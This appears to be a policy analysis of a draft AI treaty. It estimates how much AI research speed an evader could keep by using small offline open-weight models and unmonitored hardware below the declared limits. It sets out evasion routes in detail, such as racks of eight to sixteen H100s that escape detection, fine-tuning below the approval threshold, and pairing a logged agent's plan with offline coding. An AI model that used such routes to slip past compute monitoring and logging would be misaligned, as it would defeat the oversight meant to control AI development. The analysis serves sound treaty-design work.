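Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, fits that explanation. However, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, and it says that including slower or more heavily compressed models would narrow the gap modestly. None of the four measures tests an agent that works for hours on a research problem.

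Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work up to late October 2026, includes no newer study of consumer hardware, but Epoch AI's other data allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active) scores 144.9. The model came out in February 2026 and would fit on the gaming card at 4 bits. Epoch AI's record of the frontier gives 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 in mid-April, so the Qwen model was about 11 months behind the frontier.

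This estimate rests on one model, whose score is uncertain. Epoch's interval for the score runs from 141 to 151, which corresponds to a lag of about six months to more than fourteen. Epoch scored the version that Alibaba, the developer, hosts on its own servers, and the 4-bit version on a gaming card might do worse. The estimate agrees with the 2025 study but is too imprecise to show whether the lag has changed.

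### Larger open-weight models

Discussions of how far open models lag often cite a smaller number, which covers open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. For each day, Epoch matched the best open-weight model with the latest frontier model that was not significantly better. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the frontier model's. When the small Qwen model appeared, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K2.5, which scored 3.3 points higher. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year, so moving from a server to a gaming card added roughly three months to the lag.

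In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, was about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was about four months on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. It was nearly seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a newer closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it used few such simulations, and says its results do not carry over to other capabilities. If the gap is generally wider on longer tasks, that would matter for research, which requires sustained work.

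Later results on cyber tasks are less favorable to open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model on its cyber index, lagged by six to seven months. A joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

Developers' own figures suggest almost no gap between open and closed models. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 89.1% for the closed Claude Opus 5. But it warns that developers used different software around their models, so the numbers aren't comparable. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data were limited, and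 private testers often run open models through outside providers, which may lower the models' scores. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same correction applies to small models, but if it does, a lag of 6 to 12 months would become one to two years.

### Results on software and research tasks

No published result from 2026 appears to test a laptop-sized model on machine-learning research. The nearest substitute is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* continues to May 2026, but the last open-weight model added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025.

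Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes on the task suite METR used at the time. OpenAI's best model that month reached 2 hours 53 minutes, and a closed model from almost nine months earlier had reached 56 minutes. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, is a better guide to small machines, though at 4 bits it needs about 65 GB of memory and therefore a workstation. Its time horizon was 45 minutes, against 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5, released the same week. That put it about eight months behind the frontier, a lag similar to the one Epoch found with exam questions, but GPT-5's time horizon was about three times as long. Frontier models have since passed ten hours on a newer suite. METR has not published a time horizon for any recent model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

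An evader might make up for a weaker model by running it several times. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, another LessWrong post, estimates how many attempts an open model would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 51% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts. In most of the pairs compared in the post, two attempts were enough for the open model to match the closed one.

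The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's data suggest they are not. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time overall, the formula predicts 97% success after five attempts, but more attempts don't help on the tasks it always fails, so its success rate can't exceed about 67%. Someone also has to recognize which attempt succeeded, which is easy in the optimizer example but hard for open-ended research.

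Results from narrower tests are mixed. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested whether locally run open-weight models could reproduce the scripts that researchers use to prepare data from long-running population studies. The models did so with "meaningful fidelity", though the paper recommends that people review the code. The best models needed high-end consumer hardware. *Beyond Scaling* reports that a model with 4 billion parameters matched the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at searching for information and using tools in structured tasks, but it acknowledges a substantial gap in open-ended scientific reasoning and in writing code from incomplete specifications. Because the paper argues for moving agents onto small devices, its acknowledgment of this gap deserves some weight.

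Small models seem most useful for writing code that someone has specified clearly, and least useful for deciding what to try. Even Claude Opus 4.8, running in the cloud, did poorly at open-ended research in tests by Kirgis and colleagues. A weaker offline model would probably do worse, so the evader's staff would have to supply more of the judgment.

### A thousand laptops against a data center

Using many small machines could in principle make up for the weakness of each one. Suppose 1,000 laptops each generate 27 tokens a second, and a data center runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic reported, that each generate 80 tokens a second. Both speeds are illustrative and assume nonstop output, though in practice both sides would spend time waiting for experiments.

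| System | Calculation | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 laptops | 1,000 × 27 × 86,400 seconds | 2.3 billion |
| 30,000 agents in a data center | 30,000 × 80 × 86,400 seconds | 207 billion |

The data center generates about 90 times as much text as the laptops. If its agents generated text only a quarter of the time while the laptops ran constantly, it would still generate about 22 times as much.

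But the limit of 27 tokens a second applies to a single user. A machine that serves many requests at once can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Hivenet, a company that rents out computing power, measured 3,802 tokens a second on one RTX 5090 under heavy load. At that rate, 1,000 cards would generate 328 billion tokens a day, more than the data center in the example. Hivenet did not repeat the test and, according to its earlier account, the model had only 8 billion parameters.

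Research agents would gain much less from this sharing, because each needs its own cache. Under Epoch's assumptions, a 30-billion-parameter model on a 32 GB card leaves about 14 GB for caches, enough for two contexts of barely 8,000 tokens each. A card that serves many short conversations might run only one or two research agents, although it could run more with a model that has a more compact cache.

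Small offline systems also can't exchange results over a network, so people would have to carry findings from one to another. A single laptop in the example writes almost 2 million words a day, which would take 58 hours to read at 540 words a minute. Nobody needs to read most of that text, but a few people would still have to collect results from a thousand machines and decide what each should do next, which brings back some of the delays of case A. Parallel machines help most when the work consists of many independent trials that can be scored automatically.

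### What a freeze on training would change

If an agreement stopped the training of new models, a small offline system would stay at the level of the weights already available. It would still be less capable than frontier models, but measuring the lag in months would no longer mean much because the frontier would stop moving too. The last open-weight releases before the agreement would largely determine what evaders could run. Scher's 28 mechanisms include preventing both the development and the spread of models that can do AI research, and he notes that small models on consumer hardware are especially hard to detect. Developers could not rely on training released models to refuse such work, because AISI explains that anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training.

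Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year, compared with the factor of three cited in the draft agreement. This decline depends on continued research and training, so a freeze would stop most of the progress that has made small models better.

Better hardware would still help evaders. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because hardware has become more efficient. As memory became cheaper, more people could run the large open-weight models that now need servers. Over several years, an offline system could improve from the level of today's small models to that of the best weights released before the freeze, but it could not improve further without new training.

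Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little more on chosen examples, might raise that limit. In Epoch's consumer-hardware study, a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters scores 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions, while a version that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its much larger R1 model scores 62%. Under a freeze, evaders could still train small models to imitate large ones that had already been released. However, it is unknown whether similar training would improve research judgment as well as answers to science questions.

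Fine-tuning a model takes three to four times as much memory as running it, according to CodeSOTA. A 30-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision would need 180 to 240 GB, which is too much for a gaming card but fits on a few data-center chips. Training it on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The draft requires approval only for training runs of at least 10^22 FLOP, over 500 times as much, so its limits would not prevent fine-tuning at this scale.

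Better tools around the model require no training. In *ExecuGraph* (2026), five agents, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model, wrote server software and ran it to find faults. The paper reports that this improved results and that the gains held for a newer model with 30 billion parameters. The check on the newer model used only ten problems, and running the code helps most on programming tasks with a clear pass or fail. Logged agents could use the same tools, so these gains would not necessarily bring the offline system closer to them.

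## How much AI research can be tested without a monitored cluster?

Even with a good plan and working code, someone has to train models to find out whether an idea helps, and an evader has to do that on unlogged chips too. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared, so the evasion is only as useful as the experiments that can run on that much hardware or less.

### What past innovations cost to develop

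Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop the methods behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. He included only methods that the developers adopted in these models or their predecessors. The list includes ways of splitting text into tokens, optimizers, changes in model design, and techniques for spreading training over many chips.

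For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP spent training all the models in its experiments and the combined peak speed of the chips. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Barnett found that a cap of 8 H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations. So would a cap at the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which Scher rounds to around 10^21 FLOP. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at the institute that drafted the agreement, and his result supports the drafters' view that limits on chips need to be combined with restrictions on research.

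Judging by the entries in Barnett's table, "half" seems to overstate how many innovations an evader could test. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and can be checked without training a whole model. But seven of those nine concern training across many chips, so testing them takes many chips. One of them, ZeRO, used hardware equal to 50 H100s. Only 11 of the 36 clearly meet both limits of 10^21 FLOP and 8 H100s. The table has no hardware figure for 13 others, ten of which used more than 10^22 FLOP.

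The innovations that needed little computation are also mostly old. Of the twelve cataloged innovations from 2023 and 2024 that needed more than negligible computation, only one used less than 10^21 FLOP, and it ran on hardware equal to 400 H100s. The twelve typically used about 10^23 FLOP. Across the whole catalog, Barnett estimates that the FLOP behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the hardware by a factor of 2.1. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the trend. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

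These estimates may understate the compute needed, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier work on which a paper built, and later runs that confirmed a method at scale. They may also overstate it, because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economize. Barnett expects that people under a cap would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. His catalog covers only pretraining and excludes anything closed developers have not published.

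### A laptop and an unmonitored rack

The time that an experiment takes is

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Eight H100s with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, at 40% utilization, sustain 3.2 × 10^15. They finish 10^21 FLOP in 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days. A laptop that sustains 10^13 FLOP per second needs 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. The table extends this arithmetic. The speeds are illustrative.

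| Machine | FLOP per second | Original Transformer experiments (4 × 10^19) | 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10^13 | 46 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Gaming card | 10^14 | 5 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| Eight H100s | 3.2 × 10^15 | 3.5 hours | 3.6 days | 1 year |
| Sixteen H100s | 6.4 × 10^15 | 1.7 hours | 1.8 days | 6 months |

A "small" machine could be a laptop or a rack of eight H100s, which is 320 times as fast. With a laptop, an evader could have repeated the Transformer experiments in six weeks but almost none of the recent work in Barnett's catalog. The rack would have cost roughly $250,000 at the 2025 price in the draft agreement, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

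An evader with several such racks could test more ideas at once, but couldn't run a larger test than one rack allows without connecting them.

### When small results mislead

A method that wins a small test may lose its advantage in a large training run, or may gain more there. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a precise way to describe this. If an old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, a better one reaches the same level with

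C / f(C)

where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale. When f is the same everywhere, a test on a laptop gives the right answer. When f falls as C grows, a small test makes the method look better than it is, and when f rises, the method looks worse.

Better optimizers, for example, give a smaller gain as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, each carefully tuned, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW, on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, training the smallest model once takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 33 hours on the laptop in the table. Training the largest takes 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 200 days on the laptop but 15 hours on eight H100s. A researcher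 with only the laptop would probably measure the 1.4-fold speedup without learning that it shrinks on larger models, which a researcher with the H100s would soon discover.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for algorithmic gains that grow with scale, starting from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for pretraining by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual innovations on small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100. Most changes individually gave less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so combining several changes gave a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their individual gains.

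The missing gains seem to come from changes that matter more at scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The total gain from all the innovations, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, is a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and from Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data.

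The history of that rule shows how small experiments can mislead. An earlier rule, from 2020, recommended too little data, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models used to derive it. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the 2022 correction used about 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s a year.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use. That seems right for a method that looks mediocre or harmful in every small test. But their main example, the Transformer, came out of experiments that someone could repeat on a gaming card in five days. Gundlach and colleagues also used small models and found the trend by comparing several sizes, which an evader could do too. It would be harder to recognize an important trend among hundreds of ideas without knowing in advance which one will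 matter. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate a long way from their small models, and they warn that the exact multipliers are sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's trend.

Scher cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, for the view that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. In their 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they said that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and combine those that still work in larger experiments. Shazeer said that combined improvements fail to work well together "50% of the time". He also joked that a brilliant idea that seems certain to work has a 2% chance of working.

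A rough calculation shows why ideas that pass small tests still need the later stages. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 sets of training data and found that results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two sets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a small test of any idea is right equally often, and that 20 ideas in 1,000 would help at scale. The test would pass 16 of the 20 good ideas, but also 196 of the 980 bad ones. The evader would avoid 788 larger runs but still have 212 candidates, of which about one in 13 is good. Checking them all with 1.2-billion-parameter models, at 15 hours each, would take eight H100s more than four months.

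Repeating the small test helps only with random errors. If a method works on small models but not on large ones, every repetition gives the same wrong answer. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues formally that small experiments alone cannot establish that their results hold at a larger scale, so somebody has to run the larger ones. The problem is smaller for pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) because it changes smoothly as models grow.

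### Agents that experiment on a few chips

Automated research on small hardware became popular in March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch. In this program, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single chip, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats this without supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent conducted 700 experiments and found 20 improvements in Karpathy's own two-day run. If each experiment took five minutes on one H100 at 40% utilization, all 700 would total about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a tenth of Barnett's cap of 10^21.

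The improvements carried over to a larger, though still small, model. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the agent had worked on a 12-layer model and that every change also helped a 24-layer one. Together, the changes cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The agent had found a missing scaling factor, a part of the model without regularization (a guard against overfitting), and several poorly chosen optimizer settings. The result is respectable because Karpathy had already tuned this code well, but the changes were repairs to one program. Schmid adds that it was not a controlled study.

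The same method gives noisy results on a laptop. The New Guard, a website, describes 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop's graphics chip. During these, the agent discovered that its own analysis had been statistically meaningless, although it found a useful change near the end. Five minutes on a slow chip trains a model very little, and small differences between such runs may be due to chance.

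Other projects concern post-training, which turns a raw model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, released an agent called ml-intern that reads papers, finds data and trains models. Roucher reports that it took under ten hours to fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter model 12 times and raise its score on GPQA, the set of science questions, from 10% to 32%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and a starting score of 10% suggests that the raw model often failed to answer in the required form. Part of the gain probably came just from learning that form. Roucher's announcement mentions no test on a larger model.

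*PostTrainBench* gave agents a similar task and limited them to ten hours on one H100. The best agent averaged 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) closed that gap with much more hardware. They gave four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, eight chips each and a raw 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. After 104 hours and about $12,000, the agents had raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 66.5. On a second set of questions, which the researchers hadn't told the agents about, the agents' version scored 48.2 and Alibaba's scored 47.9.

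The 32 chips would exceed the monitoring threshold if they were H100s. But sixteen chips could provide the same number of chip-hours in less than nine days, so the whole project could be done on an unmonitored rack. The agents matched a released product by recombining known methods, and all four settled on the same source of data within the first hour. They also used public data that had partly come from stronger models. They trained only a 4-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't show whether their recipe would suit a much larger one.

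Agents don't reliably notice when a result stops holding. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters, then one with 22 million. Two techniques that had hurt the small model, mixup and label smoothing, helped the larger one. The agent kept its old settings without comment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of 10, so size may not have caused the reversal.

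The agent in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), which post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model, found changes that raised its internal score to record highs while its performance on the real target stayed the same. It stopped relying on the internal score, which was possible only because it could also measure the real target. An evader whose real target is the result of a large training run can't make that comparison on a small machine.

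Training might improve agents' judgment here. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) reports that an agent trained on low-compute experiments learned principles, such as how to balance the parts of a model's architecture, that helped it choose settings for high-compute ones. That would reduce the number of large runs an evader needs, although choosing settings is a narrower task than judging a new method.

In *Athanor* and *PostTrainBench*, the agents ran on frontier models in the cloud. Under the agreement, those agents would be logged. An evader in case B would also need a small offline system to do the reasoning, and on a single machine the agent and its experiments would have to share memory.

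### Which research needs large machines

The table is a rough sorting of AI research by its need for chips, based on the evidence above and a few further results.

| Kind of research | Laptop | Unmonitored rack | Work left for a large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Nearly all of it | Small checks | Measuring the constants in scaling rules |
| Tools around models | Much of it, with a weak model | Most of it | Little |
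| Data selection | A few slow comparisons | Good first rankings | Confirming the choice for large models |
| Training methods | Bug fixes and tuning of tiny models | Trends across several model sizes | Methods whose gains change at scale |
| Reinforcement learning | Very little | Early learning curves | Finding where each method levels off |
| Large-scale validation | None | None | All of it |

Theory needs chips mainly when someone has to check or calibrate it. Gundlach and colleagues could work out the gain from the Chinchilla rule with algebra, but only because others had already run the experiments that measured its constants.

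Improvements to the tools around a model appear to transfer well to other models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) improved an agent's harness, the software that decides what a model sees and which steps it takes, over many rounds with a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash. The final harness also improved the results of two much stronger models on a set of programming contests. The cheap model with the new harness beat Claude Fable 5 with the old one there, by 1,858 points to 1,796. The gains were smaller in machine-learning competitions, where Fable 5's score hardly changed. Each test run cost at most $20. If this holds in general, an evader could develop tools on a weak offline model and use them with a stronger one later.

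The comparison of training datasets in *DataDecide* could be run on an unmonitored rack. Training a 150-million-parameter model on 100 tokens per parameter takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is a little over an hour on eight H100s or 16 days on a laptop. But *DataDecide* used small models to predict results for models with only 1 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, demands more. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that methods that look better on a small budget can turn out worse on a large one. It models performance as a curve that rises and then levels off, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes as

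r(C) = r0 + (A − r0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here r0 is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two invented methods both start at 0.2 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and a Cmid of 1 unit of computation, and the second has a ceiling of 0.8 and a Cmid of 4 units. After 1 unit, the first leads by 0.40 to 0.32, so anyone who stops there will pick the method that does worse with more computation. The two are equal at 5 units, and after 16 units the second leads by 0.68 to 0.58.

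Fitting the curve to early results can show sooner which method is better, which would help an evader. According to the survey, establishing that the curve works took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or nearly three years on sixteen chips of the same kind. That result is now public, so nobody has to repeat the study.

According to Shazeer, validation at the largest scale is the only kind of work that automation doesn't speed up, because each such experiment happens only once and people then have to study the results. Even early tests may be too large for small offline machines. Dean recommended testing ideas at a thousandth of full scale. If he meant a thousandth of the computation, and a frontier run in 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, as Barnett's comparison implies, one such test would take 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, or between 18 days and six months on sixteen H100s. A developer could instead follow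 case C and take its candidates back to a monitored cluster.

An evader who only wants a better small model can skip this stage, because the tests and the final training happen at the same scale. The possible gain depends on which small machine the evader has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, which the laptop performs in 17 minutes, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware. At about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in less than a month, they estimate that better algorithms reduced it by a factor of 3,360.

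## How much of the speed survives overall?

An evader can lose no more speed than AI provides, and until recently outsiders had little data on the size of that speedup. The best estimate now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and saw data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also examined staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

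### A doubling at Anthropic

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

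METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI helps them mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic researchers see early signs of such contributions.

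The speed-up an evader would lose is the pace with AI divided by the pace without it, which METR's factor of two doesn't quite measure. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with no AI would give a larger number. Nobody has published that comparison.

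The estimate also depends on choices that outsiders can't fully check. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's team did not entirely agree. Anthropic also exercised its right to redact the report, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

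Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, a fairly short document can save a lot of research time, as someone relying on written plans from a logged agent would hope. He also said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

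Anthropic had already given lower estimates in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. It put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, and at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

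An earlier episode shows how much such estimates depend on where the analyst splits the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic fitted separate trends to its models' scores before and after a chosen release. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6. The second factor comes almost entirely from one large jump over two months, to Claude Mythos Preview, so the first is more reliable.

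Employees give much higher numbers. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on the company's chat system, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

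A controlled trial would give stronger evidence, but such trials have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of developers with and without AI no longer gave a reliable signal. Developers increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones AI helped most.

### Adding up the steps

A worker can become 12 times as fast while the project speeds up far less, because part of the project doesn't depend on the worker. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes this. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time without AI, and that step i takes a share t(i) of it. If AI makes that step f(i) times as fast, the step now takes t(i)/f(i). The new total is the sum of these times, and the speed-up is the old total divided by the new one:

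speed-up = 1 / [ t(1)/f(1) + t(2)/f(2) + ... ]

Without AI, a project might spend 20% of its time on planning, 50% on coding and analysis, and 30% waiting for experiments to run. The numbers in this example are invented but meant to be plausible. If AI made people 12 times as fast at planning, coding and analysis but didn't speed up the experiments, the whole project would go 2.8 times as fast. Even if planning, coding and analysis took no time at all, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast (1/0.30). So the employees' answers and METR's estimate are closer than they look.

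With full automation, agents do the planning, coding and analysis 50 times as fast as people:

1 / (0.20/50 + 0.50/50 + 0.30) = 1 / 0.314 ≈ 3.2

With human execution, the evader still gets its plans 50 times as fast, because it can put its questions to a logged agent. People do the coding and analysis. They gain something from a good plan, which spares them some dead ends, so the example gives them a factor of 1.5:

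1 / (0.20/50 + 0.50/1.5 + 0.30) = 1 / 0.637 ≈ 1.6

The factor of 1.5 happens to equal the gain that He and colleagues estimated for software developers. Those developers could use AI tools all day, but someone working unlogged has only the plan, so 1.5 may be too high.

About 26% of the speed-up survives. We calculate this retained share as (1.57 − 1) / (3.18 − 1), subtracting 1 from each speed-up because a speed-up of 1 means no gain from AI.

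With offline reasoning, a model on a small unlogged machine does both the planning and the coding. It is weaker and slower than the agents in a data center, and the example gives it a factor of 3. If the experiments still run at full speed, the result is

1 / (0.70/3 + 0.30) = 1 / 0.533 ≈ 1.9

If the experiments take four times as long because the evader has fewer chips, it becomes

1 / (0.70/3 + 4 × 0.30) = 1 / 1.433 ≈ 0.7

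The table shows the same cases for a project that would take people 12 months with a full cluster and no AI. It adds a mixed case, in which a logged agent writes the plan and a small offline system writes the code.

| Who does the work | Planning (months) | Coding and analysis | Experiments | Total | Speed-up | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no AI | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
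| Full automation | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 100% |
| Human execution | 0.05 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 26% |
| Offline reasoning | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 40% |
| Logged plan, offline coding | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 51% |
| Human execution, slow experiments | 0.05 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 0.65 | −16% |
| Offline reasoning, slow experiments | 0.8 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 0.70 | −14% |
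| People, no AI, slow experiments | 2.4 | 6.0 | 14.4 | 22.8 | 0.53 | −22% |

A negative share means that the evader works more slowly than people with a full cluster and no AI. AI still makes the evader's project a third faster, since the offline system needs 17.2 months and people without AI would need 22.8 months on the same small set of chips.

The mixed case deserves treaty designers' attention because an evader has no reason to choose just one route. In this example, combining routes keeps about half the speed-up, roughly twice as much as human execution alone, but it leaves a plan in the log.

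The rows with fast experiments also assume that an evader can run experiments at full speed. This is reasonable for tests small enough to fit on a few chips, but larger experiments would need as many chips as the lawful laboratory has. An evader would struggle to get access to that many, because it would have to hide a cluster or convincingly disguise its work on a monitored one.

### Which number matters most

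When people do the work, the result depends mostly on how fast they can code and analyze, and on how much of the project is waiting for experiments. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Full automation | Human execution | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 1.6 | 26% |
| Agents plan only 5 times as fast, not 50 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 26% |
| The plan saves people no coding time | 3.2 | 1.2 | 11% |
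| The plan doubles people's coding speed | 3.2 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Planning 25%, coding 65%, experiments 10% | 8.5 | 1.9 | 11% |
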